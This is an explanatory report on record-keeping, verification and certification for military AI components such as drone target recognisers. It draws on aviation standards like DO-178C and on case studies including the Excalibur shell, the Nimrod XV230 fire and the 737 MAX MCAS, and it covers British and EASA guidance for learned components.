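# Auditable development records and verification for military AI used in the field

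## Military AI in the field and what it means to verify it

Armed forces field a growing number of drones, sensors and analysis tools that contain learned components, whose behaviour comes from training on data rather than from rules a programmer wrote. The people who approve these components, deploy them in combat or are legally responsible for them want to know how they will behave, and have two main ways to find out. They can examine a component's development record, meaning the documents, data, settings, test results and approvals that show how its makers built it and who accepted it. They can also verify the component itself by checking it against its stated requirements. Aircraft makers have done both for decades with software that people write line by line, but these methods are poorly suited to learned components, and war adds difficulties that airliners don't face.

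### What a learned component is

A machine-learning developer collects examples and has a training program adjust a flexible mathematical function until it gives the right answers on them, whereas a conventional programmer writes out the procedure. For images, the function is usually a neural network, made of layers of simple units. Each unit takes numbers from the previous layer, combines them using adjustable numbers called weights, and passes on the result. To train a vehicle recogniser, people label each picture, for example as "tank" or "truck". The training program feeds in a picture, compares the output with the label, and shifts the weights slightly to reduce the error. It goes through the whole collection many times.

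In symbols, take pictures x₁ to xₙ with labels y₁ to yₙ, and write f_w for the network with weights w. Training looks for weights that make the average penalty

(1/n) · Σ L(f_w(xᵢ), yᵢ)

small, where L grows as the output departs from the label. The formula contains data and a penalty but no description of a tank, and the result of training is just a long file of numbers. Computer-vision models may have hundreds of millions of them, according to the US Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025), and the individual numbers generally have no plain meaning in terms of the problem. Where no single step has a right answer, as in steering, developers can use reinforcement learning, in which the model tries whole sequences of actions and the training program rewards those that end well.

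So the data largely take the place of a specification, and armies are gathering a lot of data. *'Half a million hours of Ukraine conflict drone footage' to be used* (Hale, 2026) reports that one company, Enabled Intelligence, plans to train drone software on 500,000 hours of footage from the war in Ukraine. Footage is of little use for training a recogniser until someone labels it. *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, a study by the Washington research institute CSIS, draws on interviews with officials and drone makers. It describes how the Avengers, a team in Ukraine's defence ministry, had to write labelling rules covering resolution, season and other factors before volunteers and companies could share the job. The Avengers also keep a separate collection for checking models, in which a given tank appears in other colours, in bushes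 or under an anti-drone net.

Machine-learning developers call the pictures they use to tune a model during training "validation data". This use of the term has little to do with validation in the engineering sense, described below. The pictures that matter to an outside tester are those in the independent test set, which the developers have never seen.

Most fielded models are fixed. Their weights don't change after training, so the model on the drone is the one that somebody tested. A model can also keep learning in use, and its performance may then drift from its test results. In practice, there is a wide range between these two cases. Zvook, a Ukrainian network of microphones that recognises drones and missiles by sound, runs fixed versions of its model but soon replaces each one. According to CSIS, it needs about a week to collect enough recordings of a new weapon, after which its makers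 update every station remotely.

### Where armed forces use them

Target recognition is the best-known use. NPR's *How AI drones are influencing the course of the Ukraine war* (2026) describes a small Ukrainian attack drone, the Lupynis-10-TFL-1, that dozens of units already fly. Its network was trained on hours of combat footage to recognise vehicles, tanks and flying objects. A pilot picks the target and lets go of the stick, and the onboard computer flies the last 500 metres.

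Guiding a drone over that final stretch is a second use of AI, flight control. CSIS credits autonomous guidance with raising the share of successful strikes from 10–20 per cent to 70–80 per cent. These figures deserve some caution because they rest on interviews, some with firms that sell the equipment, and a strike can count as successful if it lands within a "reasonable radius" of the target. But an improvement is plausible, and buyers have acted on it. Ukraine began buying 10,000 AI-enhanced drones in 2024, a small fraction of the nearly two million drones it built that year. According to Trench Art, a publication that covers the war, AI targeting spread to short-range drones on a large scale from 2025 and to fixed-wing strike drones in 2026.

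Learned components also help with navigation. When satellite signals are jammed or faked, a drone can work out where it is by comparing the roads and rivers under its camera with stored satellite images, as Ukraine's defence ministry explained to Euromaidan Press (2026). Other learned components support decisions without controlling movement. The Pentagon's Maven system picks out objects in imagery and video and directs analysts to unusual activity. *Artificial Intelligence*, an October 2026 report by GAO, the office that audits the US government for Congress, includes Maven among its examples. Pentagon officials told the auditors that, as of February 2026, the Defense Department had reported 378 uses of AI across its organisation.

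Autonomy means that people have delegated a task to a machine, which may carry it out with or without AI. A drone can hold its course using hand-written rules, while a system that uses machine learning may only advise an analyst. The advisory role is often safer, but a person can only catch errors that reach the screen. For example, Ukrainian software ranks live drone feeds by activity and moves quiet ones down the list, so people may also miss a tank that the software fails to detect.

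### What sets field use apart

A drone's radio link tends to fail during the final approach to its target. Russian units place portable jammers with a reach of about 200 to 300 metres around valuable equipment, and hills and buildings also cut the signal. Drones now get round this by locking on to the image of a target and flying on alone, as Pavlov and Hunder (2025) reported from the front in *Ukrainian Drones Use AI to Hit Targets Despite Jamming*. For verification, the lost link means that no human can correct a late mistake and that video may not come back. An attack drone that explodes also destroys its own memory.

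Unlike the turbulence an aircraft meets, an opponent adapts to military AI. Both armies in Ukraine put out inflatable tanks, false guns and new camouflage because they know what systems the other side uses to find them. Ukrainian engineers respond by retraining their models on new footage. Good test scores therefore become less reliable over time, and nobody can predict how quickly.

The places where models are used also change. In 2022 the Avengers trained models on footage from fixed roadside cameras to track Russian columns on the highways. After the Russians withdrew from northern Ukraine and vehicles stopped moving freely along roads, the models became much less useful. The team switched to drone footage, which had different angles, resolutions and object sizes, so it had to start collecting data almost from scratch.

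All this leaves little time for approval. American kits that turn ordinary bombs into satellite-guided ones reached Ukraine in February 2023, and within weeks jamming had cut their success rate. The manufacturers sent an improved version in May, Russian forces stepped up their countermeasures, and hit rates bottomed out in July, according to Ukrainian assessments that The Washington Post obtained. A year-long approval process would have ended after both the fix and the Russian response to it. The kits contain no learned component, so the pace came from the war and not from the time needed to retrain a model.

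Finally, the enemy can recover drones that fall in the field. Opponents can copy a drone's hardware within weeks, which is why Ukrainian developers encrypt the software. One widely used guidance system requires a PIN code before each mission. Someone who extracted the model's weights could test decoys against them at leisure. But encryption also makes verification harder, because an inspector who has a recovered drone but no key can read no more than the enemy can.

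### Verified, and still wrong for the war

Verification means checking whether a product meets its stated requirements, while validation means checking whether the requirements and the product suit the real use. The history of Excalibur, an American GPS-guided artillery shell, shows that a product can pass one check and fail the other. The distinction is easier to see in this case because Excalibur is a conventional weapon that uses no machine learning.

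The US Army fired the Increment 1b version of its Excalibur shell at Yuma Proving Ground in Arizona in January and February 2014. The Pentagon's independent testing office, the Director, Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E), assessed the results in *Excalibur Increment 1b M982E1*. The Army required the shell to land within 10 metres of its target, and the shell met this requirement with and without GPS jamming. The median miss was 2.0 metres for all shells and 3.7 metres for those fired over 32 kilometres without jamming. Reliability was 97 per cent, against a requirement of 90. The Army approved full production in June.

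That verification was clean, and there was some validation too, because DOT&E had read combat reports from Iraq and Afghanistan in which earlier versions did well in towns. Ukraine later received Excalibur shells. The Washington Post reported that more than half hit their targets in early 2023, but that the share fell below 10 per cent over the following months, with Russian jamming as the suspected cause. The Japan Times (2024) similarly reported that the shells worked well at first and failed as Russian forces adapted. Both newspapers drew on confidential Ukrainian reports, so their accounts are not independent. The Ukrainian assessment included the caveat that crews fired far fewer shells later on and that many went unobserved, and the Post did not specify which version of the shell Ukraine received. Ukrainian gunners did, however, stop using it.

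Nobody at Yuma necessarily made a mistake. What is missing is an operating domain, meaning the conditions for which a system is designed and approved, such as terrain, weather, sensors, targets and, in war, enemy actions. The public summary of the 2014 trial describes jamming only as present or absent, but a commander bound for Ukraine would have needed to know its type and strength. Small changes can also take a weapon outside its operating domain. An American small-diameter bomb hit its target in nearly 90 per cent of drops from aircraft, according to the same Ukrainian assessments, while the version adapted for ground launch proved ineffective.

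Certification is a formal finding by an authority that a system meets a standard for a defined use. The Army's production decision, though not quite a certification, was likewise limited to the use that the evidence covered. In an audit, someone from outside the project uses the records to reconstruct what people did. For the Yuma firings, an auditor would check whether they took place as reported, whether the shells matched those in production, and whether anyone had left out the bad shots. The shell would still have missed in Ukraine even if the records had passed all of these checks.

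The operating domain is harder to write down when a system has learned components. Engineers can state an aircraft's limits in a few lines, such as a range of altitudes and speeds. Within those limits its behaviour mostly changes smoothly, and engineers know the exceptions, like the region near the speed of sound. In many learned models, a small change of input can produce a sudden change of output, and unacceptable results can be scattered among good ones. The Department of Defense's AI guidebook says that in most cases no theory predicts where those results will occur.

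### Who does what

The developer, usually a company, collects the data and trains the model. A programme office in the defence ministry writes the requirements, signs the contract and pays. The same guidebook warns that ordinary contract terms may leave the government without access to the training data. An independent tester, who answers to neither the developer nor the programme office, tests the system. Certifying authorities then each assess one aspect, such as safety, airworthiness or cyber security. They may scale the evidence they require to the harm a failure could cause (an assurance level) or ask for a structured argument that the system is safe enough (a safety case). A legal reviewer considers whether forces can use the weapon within the law of war. The commander decides whether to use it on a given day, and needs a description of its limits that is short enough for a briefing.

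In wartime Ukraine, some of these roles overlap, since a company may gather training data through its own operations at the front. Autonomy also changes who is responsible for safety. According to the Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025), that responsibility shifts from the user to the designer, developer and tester when no operator is in continuous control. If jamming cuts a drone off from its operator, for example, preventing a mistake depends on work done months earlier.

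### An invented drone

This example and its figures are invented, but the drone resembles ones now in use. A company supplies the vehicle-recognition component for a small attack drone, a neural network with frozen weights that finds vehicles in the camera picture and sorts them into tanks, other armoured vehicles, military trucks and civilian vehicles. An operator watches the video over a radio link and chooses the target. About 500 metres from the target, jamming cuts the link. The component must keep recognising and following the chosen vehicle while conventionally written software steers the drone. If the component loses the vehicle, the drone must break off the attack.

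The programme office requires the component to recognise at least 95 of every 100 armoured vehicles in test pictures and to mistake no more than one civilian vehicle in 100 for a military one. The operating domain is daylight, open farmland without snow or fog, one model of camera, and distances up to 1,000 metres. The training pictures were all taken in a single summer.

American policy would class the weapon as semi-autonomous because a human selects the target, but the component still affects what the drone hits. A Ukrainian pilot told Pavlov and Hunder that his guidance system is trained to recognize vehicles such as cars and motorcycles, and adjusts the mark he places to fit the vehicle. If the hypothetical component adjusts to the wrong vehicle after the drone loses its link, nobody sees it happen.

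Testers can verify the first requirement by counting misses on an independent test set. Validating it is harder, because the requirement applies to single pictures, while the operator needs the drone to stay on one vehicle. At 25 metres a second, the last 500 metres take 20 seconds. At 30 pictures a second, that makes 600 pictures of the vehicle, of which a 5 per cent miss rate would lose about 30. If the misses were spread evenly, the gaps would be too short to matter. But misses tend to bunch, because a tank that passes behind trees vanishes from every picture for a second or more, and a van may come out on the other side. In November the unit moves to a snow-covered front where the opposing army has hung nets over its tanks, and the summer's test results no longer cover the conditions in which the drone will fly.

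## How aircraft and other safety-critical systems are certified

A neural network picks out vehicles for the hypothetical drone, but conventional software steers it and decides when to break off. Engineers have an established process for approving conventional software, which they developed for airliners. Its central document is DO-178C, a standard that the American industry body RTCA published in 2011 and that Europe uses under the name ED-12C. *AMC 20-115D Airborne Software Development Assurance Using EUROCAE ED-12 and RTCA DO-178*, guidance from the European aviation regulator EASA, lists the standard as one acceptable way to comply with the regulations, so it isn't strictly compulsory. But a manufacturer that chooses it should satisfy every objective for its software's level and produce all the records to prove it.

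### From failure to assurance level

Before anyone writes code, safety engineers take each function of the aircraft, such as lowering the landing gear, and ask what would happen if it failed or happened at the wrong moment. They put the effect into one of five categories, and the category determines the software's assurance level.

| Level | Worst effect of a failure | Objectives | Objectives needing an independent check |
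|---|---|---|---|
| A | Catastrophic | 71 | 33 |
| B | Hazardous | 69 | 21 |
| C | Major | 62 | 8 |
| D | Minor | 26 | 5 |
| E | None on safety | 0 | 0 |

These counts come from Rapita Systems, which sells tools for testing aircraft software. Other vendors' tables differ slightly on independence. An objective is something the developer must achieve and demonstrate, for example that tests cover every high-level requirement. Ansys' *What is DO-178C* explains that an independent check is done by somebody who did not produce the item. Moving from level C to level A adds only nine objectives but 25 independent checks, so much of the difference is in who does the checking.

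The developer submits a large body of records or keeps it ready for inspection. Plans set out at the start how the team will meet each objective. High-level requirements describe what the software must do, and low-level requirements are detailed enough to code from. Trace data link each requirement to the one above it, to the code and to its tests. Review records show who checked each document and what they found, and test records give the expected results beside the actual ones. Configuration records identify the exact version of every file and tool, so that someone else could rebuild the program the testers ran.

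Checking continues throughout development because every step can introduce errors and it is impractical to add quality by testing at the end, as Hayhurst, Veerhusen and colleagues (2001) explain in *A Practical Tutorial on Modified Condition/Decision Coverage*. NASA, the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), Boeing and an avionics firm produced the tutorial jointly. It dates from the previous edition of the standard, DO-178B, but the coverage rules described below carried over.

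### One requirement, from the drone to the test

Suppose the army requires the drone to break off its attack if it loses its target or receives an abort order. A drone that failed to do so might fly into a civilian van, so suppose also that the safety engineers call this failure catastrophic and make the steering software level A. (The standard's own categories concern the aircraft and the people aboard, so an army would have to adapt them for a weapon.)

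The software team turns the army's sentence into a high-level requirement: once the recogniser has reported no vehicle for one second, or an abort order has arrived, the software shall command a climb within 0.1 seconds. A reviewer who did not write the requirement checks that it matches what the army wanted and can be tested. A good reviewer also asks why it allows one second, since the drone covers 25 metres in that time. Someone should have recorded why that distance is acceptable.

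The camera takes 30 pictures a second, so the designer expresses the second as a count in the low-level requirement. The software adds 1 to a counter for each picture without the vehicle and resets it to zero when the vehicle reappears. It breaks off when the counter reaches 30 or an abort order has arrived. A programmer writes:

`break_off := (lost_count >= 30) or abort_received;`

Testers write their cases from the requirements, not from this line of code. After 29 pictures without a vehicle, the drone should fly on, and after 30 it should climb. It should also climb if an abort order arrives while the vehicle is in plain view. Testers also have to try abnormal inputs, such as a camera that freezes and sends no pictures. The counter then stops, and the drone flies on blind. The code correctly implements the low-level requirement, so the fault lies in the requirement, and the designer has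 to replace the count of pictures with a clock.

Trace data show what else the designer must now revisit. They might link army requirement 12 to high-level requirement 40, then to low-level requirement 113, to one line of code and to six tests. Following the links downwards can reveal a requirement that nobody implemented, and following them upwards can reveal code that meets no requirement, such as a switch that a programmer added to stop the drone breaking off during bench trials and then forgot. The links end at the recogniser's report of "no vehicle", because nobody can trace a requirement into a network's weights.

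### How much of the code the tests reached

The testers haven't seen the code, and programmers can implement the same requirement in several ways. In an example from Hayhurst and colleagues, a program that monitors a stop light can either read the red lamp directly or conclude that the light is red because green and yellow are off. Both versions give the same answer until a bulb fails, and tests written from the requirement may never include a failed bulb.

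After the tests have run, the developer assesses them by measuring which parts of the code they exercised. This is called structural coverage. If some code was not exercised, the developer has to find out whether a test is missing, a requirement is missing, or the code shouldn't be there. Writing an extra test from the code itself would not show which of these is the cause, since it would only confirm that the code does what it does.

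The required measure gets stricter as the level rises. In the drone's line of code, the whole true-or-false expression is called a decision, and its two parts, "vehicle lost" and "abort received", are called conditions.

| Measure | Required at levels | Tests that satisfy it here | A mistake that still gets through |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statement coverage: every statement runs at least once | A, B, C | Lost and abort together | The programmer wrote "and" instead of "or" |
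| Decision coverage: the decision comes out both true and false | A, B | Lost only; neither | The programmer left out the abort order |
| Modified condition/decision coverage: each condition alone changes the outcome | A | Lost only; abort only; neither | The drone breaks off for either reason but not for both at once |

Modified condition/decision coverage (MC/DC) works by comparing pairs of tests. The "neither" and "lost only" tests differ in a single condition, and the drone flies on in the first but breaks off in the second, so the loss of the vehicle can change the decision by itself. Comparing "neither" with "abort only" shows the same for the abort order. A decision with n conditions needs at least n + 1 tests, whereas trying every combination takes 2ⁿ.

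For a decision with two conditions, the saving is one test. For a decision with 36, it is the difference between 37 tests and about 69 billion, which would take almost 22 years at 100 tests a second. Hayhurst and colleagues cite a count of some 20,000 decisions in the level A software of five airborne units from 1995. About four in five had a single condition, and only two decisions had 36 or more.

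The one test that MC/DC leaves out here can matter. If the programmer had used an "exclusive or", which is true when exactly one condition holds, all three tests would pass, but a drone that had lost its vehicle and then received an abort order would resume its attack. A tester who thought to combine the two events would catch this, but the coverage figure would not show that the test was missing. Tests that reach every statement in the source code may also reach only 75 per cent or less of the machine instructions that run, so level A developers have to do extra checking wherever the compiler produces instructions that they can't trace to the source.

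### American and British military standards

Armed forces also buy equipment that doesn't fly, and their general safety standards are less strict about method. The American standard is MIL-STD-882. Revision E, the US Department of Defense's *System Safety* (2012), is still current, and AcqNotes' *MIL-STD-882E System Safety* dates its current text to 27 September 2023. Revision E may be replaced, since slides by DeLuca from 2024 report that a working group had found 62 gaps in it and outline a plan for a revision F. But a supplement that the Department of the Air Force (2026) issued on 1 May still cites revision E.

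Under this standard, a programme lists its hazards, rates each by severity and probability, reduces the risks it can, and asks an official with the right authority to accept the remaining risk. Nobody has a sound way to estimate the probability that a given software function will fail, so engineers replace the probability rating for software with a rating of how much control the software has. The ratings range from software that acts with no chance for anybody to intervene to software with no bearing on safety.

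Severity and control together give an index from 1 to 5, which sets the level of rigour. At index 1 the programme must analyse the requirements, architecture, design and code, and test safety functions in depth. At index 2 it may skip the code analysis, and at index 3 the design analysis too. Index 4 requires only safety-specific testing, and index 5 requires nothing further. The drone's steering software would get index 1, because nobody can intervene after the link fails. Software that only influences an operator's decision gets index 3, even where the possible harm is catastrophic. Index 3 seems too lenient for the Ukrainian feed-ranking software, since analysts may never see its errors.

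By default, a contractor has to follow only the standard's definitions and general requirements. It has to perform the more detailed tasks only if the contract names them, so an auditor should read the contract before judging what is missing from the file.

British practice centres on the safety case, an argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a given use in a given setting. The UK Ministry of Defence's *Defence Standard 00-056 Part 1*, which covers safety management for whole systems, requires the contractor to make this argument. For the drone, one claim might be that it always breaks off within 1.1 seconds of losing its vehicle. The supporting argument would be that the software detects the loss and then commands a climb, and that the motors respond. Test results, coverage reports and reviews would support each step, and the case would list its assumptions, such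 as the camera never freezing, so that a critic could challenge any part of it.

The committee that wrote DO-178C decided in advance what evidence is enough for all aircraft, whereas a developer using a safety case must argue afresh for each system that the evidence is enough, and persuade somebody of it. Britain moved its standard towards the safety-case approach in a 2004 revision. Hamilton (2005), in *A New Concept in Defence Safety Standards*, expected this to allow more flexibility, especially for bought-in components, but also expected suppliers and buyers to struggle while they learned to justify safety claims. The ministry has since removed some of that flexibility by changing every "should" to "shall" in Issue 8 of 00-056 Part 1, to avoid commercial ambiguity.

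A companion standard, Defence Standard 00-055, covers software and programmable hardware. Its current edition, the UK Ministry of Defence's *Requirements for Safety of Programmable Elements (PE) in Defence Systems* (2021), allows the use of established civil methods. The contractor and the ministry agree on an open standard, such as DO-178C, and on how much evidence to produce. The Defence Safety Authority's *Software and Programmable Hardware* (2026), a code of practice for munitions, covers both agreements and adds independent technical evaluation. A British safety case can therefore include a full set of DO-178C records as evidence for one of its claims.

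### Why authorities judge how software was made

The usual target in civil aviation is no more than one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours. A billion hours is about 114,000 years, so no manufacturer can demonstrate that rate through test flights. Engineers can test many samples of a mechanical part and measure how they wear, but software doesn't wear out, and every copy contains the same mistakes, which stay hidden until a particular input triggers them. Hayhurst and colleagues conclude that the usual statistical methods of quality control don't apply to software, and that any verdict on a program's quality is risky unless every possible input has been tested.

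Authorities therefore look at where mistakes come from. People make them at identifiable steps, such as when they misread a requirement or mistype a condition, and a second person can check each step and record the check. These records are indirect evidence about the product. This fits the aerospace definition in *Recommendations on Evidence and Process for Certification of Learning-enabled Components* (Agogino, Brat and colleagues, 2024), where evidence consists of what the development process leaves behind, together with checkable statements that confirm, directly or indirectly, that the product meets its requirements.

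A good process does not guarantee a safe product. A team can meet all 71 objectives while implementing a requirement that is wrong. DO-178C also assigns no failure rate to any software level, so inferring "one in a billion" from "level A" relies on engineering judgement, not measurement. Regulators accept the general point. The Joint Authorities Technical Review's *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019), by a team from the FAA, NASA and nine other aviation authorities, warned in its covering letter that complying with every rule "does not necessarily ensure safety", because the rules can't foresee every way in which complex systems interact.

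Much of what a DO-178C developer produces concerns the product as well as the process, since the tests run on the actual program and the coverage figures describe its actual code. The safety record has also been good. In the five years before the review, airliners worldwide had about one fatal crash per 2.5 to 3 million flights, and American airlines had lost one passenger in more than ten years. But software standards don't account for all of that. Airliners also have duplicated systems, trained crews and decades of corrections after accidents, and they don't face an adversary that adapts to defeat them. Copying the paperwork would not give a military programme these advantages. The stronger argument for records is that if nobody can show which version they tested or who reviewed the requirements, there is little reason to trust the test results.

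### A safety case that missed the fire

RAF Nimrod XV230, a reconnaissance aircraft, caught fire in the air over Afghanistan on 2 September 2006, and all 14 people on board died. Haddon-Cave (2017), in *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World*, attributed the fire to leaking fuel that touched an exposed hot pipe. The failure was purely technical and involved no enemy action or software.

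The Nimrod had a recent safety case. It was prepared between April 2001 and March 2005 and cost more than £400,000, according to passages from the official inquiry quoted in the London Review of Books' *Normalisation of Deviance*. Haddon-Cave, who led the inquiry, called it "a lamentable job from start to finish". Aerossurance's *Loss of RAF Nimrod MR2 XV230 and the Haddon-Cave Review* reproduces his view that careful work would have identified the fire risk and prevented the loss of the aircraft.

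He blamed the failure on a widespread belief that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown for 30 years. The people preparing the case had in effect assumed its conclusion. Their belief also has the weakness described above, since 30 years of flying by a small fleet adds up to far too few hours to rule out a rare catastrophe.

*The Nimrod Review* (2009) found that the contractor had left about 40 per cent of the hazards in the aircraft's safety case "open" and 30 per cent "unclassified". An auditor with no knowledge of fuel systems could have counted them and asked why the work was being treated as finished. Checking whether the closed hazards had been properly examined is harder, because someone has to inspect the aircraft itself. Risktec's *The folly of ‘paper safety’* reports that Haddon-Cave, who led the review, wanted to remedy what he called "paper safety" by replacing safety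 cases with "risk cases" that would be succinct, proportionate and written in-house. A shorter case is easier to check, but it can still be bad if the people writing it already believe the aircraft is safe.

### Assumptions that outlived the design

Boeing's 737 MAX completed the full civil certification process in 2017, and two of them later crashed within five months of each other. Both accidents involved MCAS, a function in the flight control computer that lowers the nose by moving the horizontal stabilizer at the tail. It relied on one of the two sensors that measure the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *Final Committee Report* recounts that a faulty sensor triggered MCAS more than 20 times on Lion Air flight 610 on 29 October 2018. All 189 people aboard died, according to the NTSB, the American accident investigator.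 On 10 March 2019, MCAS forced down Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 in the same way, about six minutes after take-off.

MCAS did what its designers had specified, so better coverage of its code would not have helped. The problems were in the specification and in who knew about it. Boeing first designed MCAS for a particular high-speed turn. During flight testing, the company extended it to low speeds to improve the aircraft's behaviour near a stall, and gave it much more power to lower the nose. AIN (2020), citing an inspector general's timeline, reported that Boeing did not submit certification documents describing this change. The FAA's flight-test staff knew about the change, but key certification engineers and the people who set the level of pilot training told the inspector general that they did not.

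The Joint Authorities Technical Review found that the certification plans and the preliminary safety assessment still described the earlier design. Many of the documents were revisions of those for the previous 737, so the description of MCAS was scattered across several documents. The FAA received a summary of the hazard assessment, but the details, including important assumptions, stayed in Boeing's internal papers. The reviewers also heard that the authorities had agreed to leave one aircraft-level safety assessment out of the plan, but they could find no separate record of the agreement.

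An auditor could have questioned Boeing's assumption that a pilot would respond correctly within 4 seconds of a malfunction. At 0.27 degrees a second, MCAS would move the stabilizer only about 1 degree in that time, which a pilot could overcome. The 4 seconds came from FAA guidance for test pilots, who know which fault is coming. The reviewers found no study that supported the figure, and working airline pilots had taken much longer to respond in a NASA experiment.

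The other assumption was that the aircraft had a one-in-1,000 chance of being in the relevant part of its flight range. A hazardous failure of MCAS had to be no more likely than one in 10 million, so Boeing's analysis required the system itself to achieve only one in 10,000. The reviewers thought the guidance behind the one-in-1,000 figure was meant to help choose flight tests, not to support a calculation like this.

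Clearer records might have prevented the crashes. The reviewers thought that if FAA engineers had fully understood MCAS, they would probably have demanded a formal analysis, which would probably have revealed that the stabilizer could overpower the elevator, the surface that pilots use to raise the nose. This judgement was made in hindsight, but it is plausible because the facts existed and had not reached the people who needed them. A small omission also mattered in the Lion Air crash. The day before, another crew had met the same fault on the same aircraft and saved it by cutting power to the stabilizer. The captain logged the warnings but not the use of the cutoff switches, so the next crew took off without knowing how the problem had been solved.

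The file would still have needed a reviewer with the time and independence to challenge it. The FAA at first kept responsibility for approving the MCAS safety documents, then delegated it to a unit inside Boeing whose members act on the regulator's behalf. In February 2021 the inspector general of the Department of Transportation, the FAA's parent department, concluded that Boeing and the FAA had followed the established certification process, but that limitations in the FAA's guidance and processes had led to a significant misunderstanding of MCAS. The inspector general also found that the structure of Boeing's unit did not give its staff enough independence. The FAA accepted all 14 recommendations. The inspector general lists two as still open, including one to update the rule for certifying changes to existing aircraft.

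## Why requirements cannot be traced through a learned component

The invented drone's trace data stop at the recogniser's report of "no vehicle", with only a file of weights behind it. A common argument goes from there to the conclusion that aviation's methods can't certify learned components:

1. To certify software, a developer must trace each low-level requirement to the part of the program that implements it.
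2. A trained network has no low-level requirements, because no weight stands for "recognise a tank".
3. Measuring code coverage doesn't help, because a handful of pictures will run all of the network's code.
4. The developer therefore can't produce the evidence on which certification usually rests.

The argument works well for software that interprets pictures. But each step has exceptions, and they suggest what an army could ask for instead.

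### Whether certification needs the trace

The first step is a fair description of DO-178C, at least at its stricter levels. But DO-178C is only one accepted way of meeting the airworthiness rules, and the FAA has agreed to another for a neural network. Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer describe the case in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification*. Collins Aerospace wanted a compact network to replace a computation-heavy algorithm that advises pilots on cruising altitude. It gave the FAA a description of the network and its operating domain, an account of the training data and process, and test results. Collins and the FAA then agreed in a formal paper how such evidence could satisfy the rules.

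Cofer works for Collins, so this is partly a company's account of its own success. The software is also only level D, and a pilot can ignore its advice. The case shows that a regulator will negotiate over the form of the evidence, but it is much weaker evidence about a component that nobody can overrule for the last 500 metres of an attack. A British safety case leaves similar room for negotiation.

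### What stands in for a low-level requirement

The second step has wide support in the industry. In 2019 SAE International, an engineering standards body, and EUROCAE, its European counterpart for aviation equipment, set up a joint committee on AI. Its first product was a "statement of concerns", *Artificial Intelligence in Aeronautical Systems* (SAE AIR6988, 2021), which assesses whether existing aerospace standards are compatible with machine learning. The committee's later slides, *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), describe conventional software as designed by people for other people to read, with source code that can be traced to functional requirements. In machine learning, according to the slides, the machine develops the low-level design, which is "not directly traceable to functional needs".

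According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, the statement raises other concerns, such as whether the training data are sufficient and how conventional systems should handle a component whose performance is probabilistic. They report that it concludes that traditional methods are not sufficient on their own.

A network's training data can be seen as something like low-level requirements, and Agogino and colleagues describe the data as encoding them. A picture of a tank under a net, labelled "tank", specifies the correct output for that case, and a reviewer can check the label. But 500,000 labelled pictures specify 500,000 separate cases and give no rule for the cases in between, so a reviewer who has approved every label still can't predict the network's response to a new picture. Agogino and colleagues accept this, and say that engineers can't readily establish the usual kind of traceability for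 functions such as perception.

For some functions, engineers can check a learned component against a complete specification. Collins has one in the old altitude algorithm, so its engineers can compare the network's answers with the algorithm's on as many inputs as they like. No such algorithm exists for recognising a tank, so the argument that requirements cannot be traced through a learned component is strongest for target recognition.

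Developers can also look for partial explanations, for example with heatmaps that mark the areas of a picture that influenced the output. A heatmap might show that a network relied on the mud around a tank and ignored its hull. This is useful, but it only describes how the trained network handled one picture, whereas a requirement is set before training starts and defines what the network should do.

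### What coverage misses

Each unit in a typical network does something like this:

`output := max(0, w1*x1 + w2*x2 + b)`

The program runs the same line of code for every unit, with different weights each time. Any picture passes through every unit, so a single test case can give 100 per cent coverage, as Bezzecchi and colleagues point out. If somebody replaced the tank recogniser's weights with those of a network trained on cats, the code and the coverage figure would stay the same.

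Coverage never showed that conventional code was correct either, and it still works as usual for the conventional code around the network, such as the part that resizes each picture. For the network itself, testers can measure how much of the operating domain their pictures cover. This is a sensible substitute, but a tool can list every branch in a program, while nobody can be sure that a list of the domain's features is long enough. Even if six features, such as distance, light and type of vehicle, were enough to describe the drone's domain, dividing each into five ranges would give 15,625 combinations to cover.

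So the fourth step is correct, and the usual evidence for the model is missing. Whether other evidence can replace it depends on what the authorities ask for.

### The British answer

The UK Ministry of Defence's directive JSP 936, *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence* (2024), warns that in machine learning traceability is "often lost" at the low-level stage, making it difficult to ensure that the software meets the requirements passed down to it. For major and higher-risk systems, the ministry wants a recorded and agreed argument for using AI instead of another approach.

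JSP 936 tells engineers to document and trace a requirement as before if they can break it down in the usual way. For instance, a few lines of conventional code could implement a rule that the drone ignores anything beyond 1,000 metres. For learned behaviour, paragraph 144 requires the developer to demonstrate that the training algorithm and the data requirements together meet the intent of the high-level requirement. Paragraph 145 adds that the high-level requirements must describe the operating context, including how the training and test data are distributed.

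Under these rules, requiring the drone to "recognise at least 95 of every 100 armoured vehicles" would no longer be enough. The programme office would also have to state what share of the pictures should show each type of vehicle, distance, background and season. Anyone who had to specify that 100 per cent of the pictures should show summer would have a good chance of spotting the problem before November.

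The directive also requires an analysis of the hazards that AI introduces, including failures in the data. Suppose the people labelling pictures had marked everything under a camouflage net as a tank. The developer would have to report this hazard to the engineers responsible for the whole drone, who might then require the operator to confirm any target under a net.

A reviewer can use these paragraphs to trace a requirement to a description of the data, and from there to the pictures. Linking the pictures to the network's behaviour still depends on testing. Paragraph 144 gives no measure of when the data and algorithm have met "the intent", so a contractor and a programme office could disagree about it in good faith.

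A contractor and an auditor could also misunderstand each other about testing. In JSP 936, developers use "test data" to decide when they have trained the model enough, and a separate team checks the result with "verification data". EASA calls the developers' set "validation data" and the independent set "test data". A contractor who reports a good score on test data may mean either set, so an auditor should ask whether the developers had seen the data.

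### EASA's learning assurance

In its March 2024 concept paper, EASA proposes "learning assurance" for the parts of a system through which requirements can't be traced. This covers all the planned work to find and correct errors in the learning process until there is enough confidence that the component meets its requirements and can handle new inputs.

Engineers usually draw conventional development as a V, going down from requirements to code and back up through tests of larger and larger parts. EASA's version for learned components is a W, because the developer goes down and up twice. On the first pass, the developer sets requirements for the component and its data, prepares the data, chooses a type of network and training settings, trains the model and checks it on independent data. On the second pass, the developer turns the trained model into software for the onboard computer and tests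 it again.

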